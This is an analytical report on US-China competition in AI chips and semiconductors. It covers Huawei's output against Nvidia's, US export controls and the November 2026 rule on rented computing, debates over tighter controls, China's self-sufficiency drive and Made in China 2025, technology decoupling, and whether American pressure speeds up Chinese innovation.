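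The gap is wider in AI chip output. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. With a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast, Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's computing power. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

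Other Chinese companies report better results. Iluvatar CoreX announced that one of its chips had beaten Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Results on measures the manufacturer chose are weak evidence of general performance, and fast chips help little if the company cannot make enough of them. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

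Total computing capacity is harder to count, so Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to examine one large site in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much power the buildings could supply to computers, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Their range was 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 per cent, so Horinger would be much smaller than Colossus 2 even at the upper end. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

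Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the United States and China if China spreads its chips over more places. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, little more than twice as much. But these figures measure electrical power, much of it used for ordinary computing rather than AI, and Chinese AI chips do less work per watt. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, projects that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use.

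China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days models that anyone can download took to reach the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The method leaves out Chinese models that the public cannot download and unreleased American ones, so it does not exactly measure the distance between the countries. Even so, a delay of about three months is much shorter than Huawei's four years in chips.

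The quality of China's AI models is a poor guide to the quality of its chips, because Chinese developers also use American chips. They bought some legally, smuggled others and rented more in foreign data centres. Huawei's own processors also depended partly on foreign factories. Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million pieces of silicon for its AI processors, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Each Ascend 910C contains two, so this was enough for a million processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 by March 2026.

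### Rented computing and the dispute over enforcement

The Trump administration has loosened some of the controls it inherited. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued that January. It blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, in April and allowed them again in the summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of the much faster H200. Nvidia's best chips remained off limits, but Chinese companies could still rent them in third countries.

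In November 2026 the government moved to close that route. A rule in force since 19 November requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated for each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total of nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

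The rule also adds licence requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the new rule, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. This unusual arrangement reflected a dispute over enforcement.

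Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to protect relations with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments replied that the investigation began in 2024 and had included inspections in Singapore. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations on the Entity List on 23 November. Some members of Congress want a say over licences for advanced chips, a system for tracking the chips, and pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls.

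### The case for tighter controls and the case against relying on them

McGuire argues that chipmaking equipment is the best place to apply pressure. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies have 80 to 85 per cent of the world market, and their machines are exceptionally hard to copy. An extreme ultraviolet machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10 to 15 years to make anything as good. McGuire calculated from company roadmaps that Huawei's best AI chip would fall from 20 per cent of the power of the best American one in 2025 to 4 per cent by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figure of a seventh for 2026 is consistent with that, although the two may not measure the same thing.

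McGuire attributes most of China's remaining progress to gaps in the rules. To close them, McGuire proposes banning sales to China of any tool that handles 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced factories use, and applying the foreign direct product rule to allies until they match the ban. McGuire also wants to stop foreign engineers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. The purchases by YMTC and the boom in ASML's sales support this explanation, but it is hard to refute because a supporter can blame any Chinese success on a loophole. The wafer ban would also cost toolmakers heavily, because each of the big ones gets about 40 per cent of its revenue from China.

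Charles Wessner, an adviser at CSIS, is more sceptical. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, which he wrote with Sujai Shivakumar and Thomas Howell, argued that the measures had set China back only briefly. Controls on tools can work, because tools are heavy, few and hard to install. But chips are small and companies make them by the million, so smuggling will continue. Singapore has charged three men over servers worth $390 million that went to Malaysia with banned Nvidia chips in them. American companies also lose revenue that would have paid for research, and they see less of what their Chinese competitors are doing. Chinese firms may need only products that are nearly as good. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

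DeepSeek R1, a model that roughly matched leading American systems in January 2025, supports the point about "nearly as good" products. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The three CSIS writers cite Chinese laboratory work on transistors made of new materials and on carbon nanotubes, but neither is close to replacing silicon in factories. Huawei's shortage in 2026 also suggests that workarounds have not yet produced enough chips.

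McGuire and Wessner agree that controls can delay China and that tools are easier to control than chips, but they disagree about how much a delay matters. Rhodium Group connects the importance of a delay to whether AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors without human help. If they can, and the first country to do so gains a decisive lead, a delay of even a year or two could matter enormously. If progress stays gradual, China has time to catch up, and lost sales and China's incentive to replace American technology matter more.

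The effect of either policy is also limited in Rhodium's projections for 2030. The United States would have five times as much computing power as China if Washington let Chinese firms rent computing from American cloud companies and China failed to expand its own chip production. The ratio would be the same if Washington enforced strict controls and China's production expanded well. With strict controls and weak Chinese production, the United States would have seventeen times as much.

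## Chinese self-reliance and technology decoupling: forecasts and results

American chip controls work only as long as China needs foreign technology, and Beijing was trying to reduce that need years before the controls began. This policy is called self-reliance, and China can achieve it to varying degrees. Complete self-sufficiency in a product would mean that Chinese production met all of China's demand for it. Technology decoupling is a decline in trade, investment, joint research and shared standards between the United States and China.

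Chipmaking equipment shows that China can become more self-reliant without becoming self-sufficient or completely decoupling from the United States. Domestic suppliers provided 35 per cent of the equipment that China's chip industry used in 2025, up ten percentage points in a year, according to *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). The industry still bought about two-thirds of its equipment abroad, some of it from American companies.

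### Laskai on Made in China 2025

Laskai wrote about Made in China 2025 in March 2018, a week after the Trump administration announced $60 billion in tariffs against China. On the day of the announcement, the US Trade Representative published a report on Chinese trade practices that cited the plan 116 times. Beijing had approved it in 2015 to move the country into robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles and other advanced industries. Laskai considered this a normal ambition for a country with rising wages, but objected that China meant to replace the existing high-technology economies rather than join them. The plan called for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and basic materials by 2025.

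Laskai argued that such quotas broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules against substituting domestic technology for imports. Chinese officials replied that the more detailed targets were not official policy. Laskai cited a report by the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, which argued that officials used internal and semi-official documents to give companies their targets without openly breaking the rules.

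Laskai was just as worried that China would get the technology by buying foreign companies, demanding their know-how in return for access to its market, and spying. The main example was Aixtron, a German maker of chipmaking equipment. Its share price fell after San'an Optoelectronics, a Chinese customer, cancelled a critical order on what Laskai considered dubious grounds. Shortly afterwards, in 2016, Fujian Grand Chip, a supposedly private Chinese company, tried to buy Aixtron. A national chip fund controlled by Beijing had invested in both Chinese companies. Government officials stopped the takeover at the last moment. The sequence looks coordinated, but Laskai acknowledged that such evidence is circumstantial.

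These methods worked better in some industries than in others. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a study for Congress, describes how China acquired high-speed rail technology by making foreign manufacturers form joint ventures with Chinese ones. China could not put the same pressure on the leading chipmakers, because its export factories needed their chips. It met most of its targets in about half of the plan's sectors, including electric vehicles and ships, but missed them in chips. Laskai had warned that success could devastate exporters such as Germany and South Korea. So far, that warning fits cars better than chips. Chinese brands' share of the EU electric vehicle market grew more than eightfold between 2019 and 2023.

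Laskai wanted Washington to insist on equal access to the Chinese market but compared Trump's tariffs to a wrecking ball, partly because the steel tariffs also hit allies. Laskai preferred stricter screening of Chinese investment, a WTO case, a return to the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, and more spending on education and science. That year, Congress tightened screening by expanding the powers of the committee that reviews foreign investment. Screening can block another bid like the one for Aixtron, but Beijing can still fund factories in China.

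### Beijing's response and the "3-5-2" order

In the review of 2019, Segal described China's response to American pressure as a renewed push for "core technologies", more varied suppliers and tighter limits on foreign products. Beijing gave chipmakers and software developers five-year tax breaks in May 2019 and created a $29 billion chip fund in October. Segal correctly predicted that Xi Jinping would keep trying to reduce dependence on foreign technology, though this was easy to forecast. MERICS, which Laskai had cited, reports a further funding round of 344 billion yuan (€44 billion) in May 2024. In September 2026 Beijing made chips the first task in its five-year plan for electronics manufacturing (Chi 2026: *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*).

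The "3-5-2" order, which Segal dated to December 2019, gave government offices and other public bodies three years to remove their foreign computers and software. It was named for its schedule of 30 per cent in 2020, 50 per cent in 2021 and the remaining 20 per cent in 2022.

It is unclear how much equipment the offices had replaced by the deadline, but the policy behind the order continued. Sinolytics' *China's semiconductor landscape* describes how a state procurement programme called Xinchuang has given Chinese processor makers a protected market in the public sector, although they still have only a small share of the whole Chinese market. That small share does not show that the order failed, since most computers in China are outside government offices. In 2024, two years after the first deadline, the industry ministry reportedly extended the policy to telecoms operators, telling them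 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

In *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance*, an essay published outside the blog in the journal China Leadership Monitor, Segal (2021) argued that complete self-reliance was unrealistic, that Chinese leaders knew it, and that success would be a matter of degree. He expected little progress in the near term, especially in chips, but thought China more likely to become self-reliant and resilient over a longer period. As an example of waste, he described HSMC, a Wuhan chip company whose founders promised to make 14-nanometre chips at once and then move to 7-nanometre ones. Local government investment reached 15.3 billion yuan before the project collapsed as a fraud. Segal thought Beijing could tolerate such losses, as a venture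 capitalist does, if enough of its other investments succeeded.

This standard is weak because almost any increase counts as some success. The essay also made a firmer forecast, correctly predicting that China was unlikely to break the American hold on advanced chipmaking equipment and design tools in the immediate future.

### How much of its own demand China meets

In December 2024, Feakin's CFR post put China's self-sufficiency in chips at 16 per cent, against a goal of 70 per cent by 2025. That figure was probably several years old, since the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives 16.6 per cent for 2020 and Segal's essay gave 16 per cent for 2021. Both the commission and CSIS put the rate at about 30 per cent in 2025.

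Segal, Feakin and CSIS all apply the 70 per cent goal to chips, but the commission describes it as a goal for components and materials across the whole economy. The semi-official roadmap for chips set a target for Chinese suppliers to reach half of the domestic market by 2020, and China missed both goals.

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) cites a higher estimate from the newspaper Nikkei, 33 per cent in 2024. Estimates can differ in whether they count the output of foreign-owned plants in China, whether they measure chips by value or by number, and whether they include chips that China imports and then re-exports inside phones and computers. Ownership cannot explain why Nikkei's figure is higher than the 30 per cent for 2025, because Nikkei counted only Chinese companies, which should make its figure lower. The two estimates must measure supply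 or demand differently, so they do not show that China's self-sufficiency fell in 2025.

Output figures are even less useful for this purpose. China made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). But its demand for chips also grew, and a unit count gives a cheap power regulator the same weight as an AI processor.

China has done best in mature chips, those of 28 nanometres and above. The commission found that Chinese firms' share of world capacity for mature logic chips rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to about a third in 2023. Some analysts expect China to be self-sufficient in mature chips by 2030. The commission worried that Chinese overproduction would drive down prices, but Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries ran at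 full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026. Chinese customers accounted for much of the demand.

For advanced chips, however, Goldman Sachs estimates that China's supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below fell 92 per cent short of demand in 2025 (reported by fnnews, 2026). The bank expects supply to grow by 46 per cent a year until 2035 and demand by 17 per cent. Those rates imply that Chinese factories made roughly 9,000 such wafers a month in 2025, when the country needed almost 130,000. After ten years of this growth, China would still lack about a third of the wafers it needed.

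This may be compatible with a projection, cited by CSIS, that Chinese suppliers would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, although the two seem to conflict. Market share is usually credited to the company that sells a chip, wherever the chip is made, and export controls limit foreign companies' sales in China, which raises Chinese suppliers' share.

The figure of 35 per cent for chipmaking equipment comes from China's semiconductor industry association, which put the share at 25 per cent in 2024, but the commission's figure for the third quarter of that year was 16 per cent. Chinese firms supply over 40 per cent of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition tools but remain far behind in lithography, and a high average share is of little use to a factory that lacks one essential machine. CSIS cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an extreme ultraviolet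 machine. Its builders reportedly included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines, so it is not yet an independent source of supply.

Thirteen Chinese executives have proposed a target of 80 per cent self-sufficiency in chips by 2030, along with a trial 7-nanometre production line that uses only Chinese equipment. To reach the 80 per cent target, China would have to raise its self-sufficiency rate by more in five years than it did in the previous ten.

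### One technology system or two

In the review of 2018, Segal wrote that the contest might end in two technology systems, with other countries "forced to choose" between them. He ended the post a little more firmly, writing that the result "increasingly looks like separate spheres of technology influence". A line under the headline suggested the split might come in 2019, but it did not.

Both governments have since closed parts of their markets. CSIS reports that Beijing is discouraging companies from buying American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary" and plans to limit imports. In July 2026 Chinese AI companies were buying more domestic chips under direct official pressure, according to *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026). Congress expanded the limits on investment in China in late 2025, and the US communications regulator restricted drone imports.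 American chip exports to China have fallen by 22 to 36 per cent since 2020, according to *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026), a commentary on a European Commission study.

China has also built its own system of export controls. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) trace it from the Export Control Law of 2020 through a list of "unreliable" foreign companies, rules against complying with foreign sanctions, and a 2024 regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2025 Beijing introduced further controls on strategic materials, including some rare-earth processing technologies. Table.Media's *How China's export controls are changing in the context of strategic adjustments* describes the newer kinds of Chinese control as overwhelmingly retaliatory, and finds that more than half of the actions in 2025 exploited a global chokepoint.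 According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), China has also used its hold on critical minerals to punish Japan for statements about Taiwan.

The newest proposal is the commerce ministry's October 2026 draft of controls on 23 AI technologies, which AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models abroad, but it exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public and does not cover use through websites and apps. Foreign users would therefore keep access to many Chinese models.

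Export controls are poor evidence of decoupling because they hurt only countries that still buy the product. Segal noted in the 2021 essay that Chinese leaders regard other economies' dependence on China as a form of self-reliance, and quoted Xi calling it a deterrent against foreigners who might cut off supplies. Beijing apparently wants to rely less on other countries while keeping them dependent on China, whereas decoupling would leave the two systems with little to do with each other.

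Many of the old connections between the American and Chinese technology industries remain. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), American chipmakers buy more than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths they need. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sponsored the industry's 2026 trade fair in Shanghai. Nvidia has permission to sell its H200 chip to China. Developers anywhere can download leading Chinese AI models and run them on their own computers. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service.

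The separation has also been uneven. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the two governments escalated their restrictions during 2025 and then negotiated to withdraw them. China suspended its mineral controls for a year, while Washington cut tariffs and delayed restrictions on the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. CNAS warned that this truce was fragile, and the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing has since tested it.

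Many other countries under pressure to choose sides have avoided a single answer. ETNC (2026), a network of European research institutes that study China, sums up Sweden's approach as "National security at home, free trade abroad". The United States has organised a group called Pax Silica to build AI supply chains without China. Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts note in *Pax Silica* that Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are essential to making advanced chips, had not joined. Yet the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025 because it feared the company was moving operations and intellectual property to China. Countries seem to decide product by product, and Segal's forecast is coming true for telecoms equipment and perhaps AI chips, but not for the technology system as a whole.

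### Whether US pressure speeds up Chinese innovation

In January 2021 Dudley wrote that American policy was likely to accelerate "China's pursuit of indigenous innovation". Feakin made a similar argument in 2024 but also suggested that the constraints might lead to breakthroughs. Evidence that China is trying harder supports Dudley's claim but not Feakin's, which is about results.

Both claims depend on what China would have done without the controls. Much of the state money would probably have come anyway. Beijing began its largest chip programme in 2014 and 2015, and Laskai was already writing about its aims a year before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. But without the controls, Chinese chipmakers might have lacked customers. For decades officials had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were better. Segal argued in the 2021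 essay that the controls had removed the choice to buy foreign chips and given private companies the same interest in self-reliance as the state.

The history of chipmaking equipment supports this. According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, despite state support since 2014, and their share rose sharply afterwards. Huawei also changed its behaviour. In the collection by Qiao-Franco and colleagues, Douglas Fuller describes the company as a driving force behind a Chinese supply chain that could withstand sanctions.

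But the timing does not prove that the controls caused all of the increase. A boom in mature-chip factories created demand for machines that Chinese firms could already make. Beijing also reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers before it approves an expansion. It might have imposed such a rule without American pressure, though probably later.

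Klement's argument that the controls failed is weaker. It relies on the growth of China's share of the world chip industry between 2017 and 2023, but most of that period came before the controls began in October 2022, and that share includes older chips that the controls never covered. CSIS makes the opposite mistake when it presents a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022 as following the controls, since most of that year also came before them.

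The controls also deprived Chinese factories of machines, parts and engineers they needed. The commission concluded that they had probably delayed China's advanced chipmaking further. The effect seems to depend on how close China already was to a substitute. The controls probably helped Chinese makers of etching tools win customers, but in advanced processors they have so far set China back more than the extra effort has moved it forward. Dudley was right about the effort, although self-reliance was already prominent in Beijing's economic plans when the post appeared. It is still unclear whether the breakthroughs Feakin suggested will happen.

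Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others now use the same argument against tighter controls. Rhodium Group describes their position as being that more restrictions would speed up Chinese self-reliance, while sales would keep China dependent on American computing. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 is evidence against the second claim. Even if the controls did push China towards its own chips, lifting them now might not bring the customers back.
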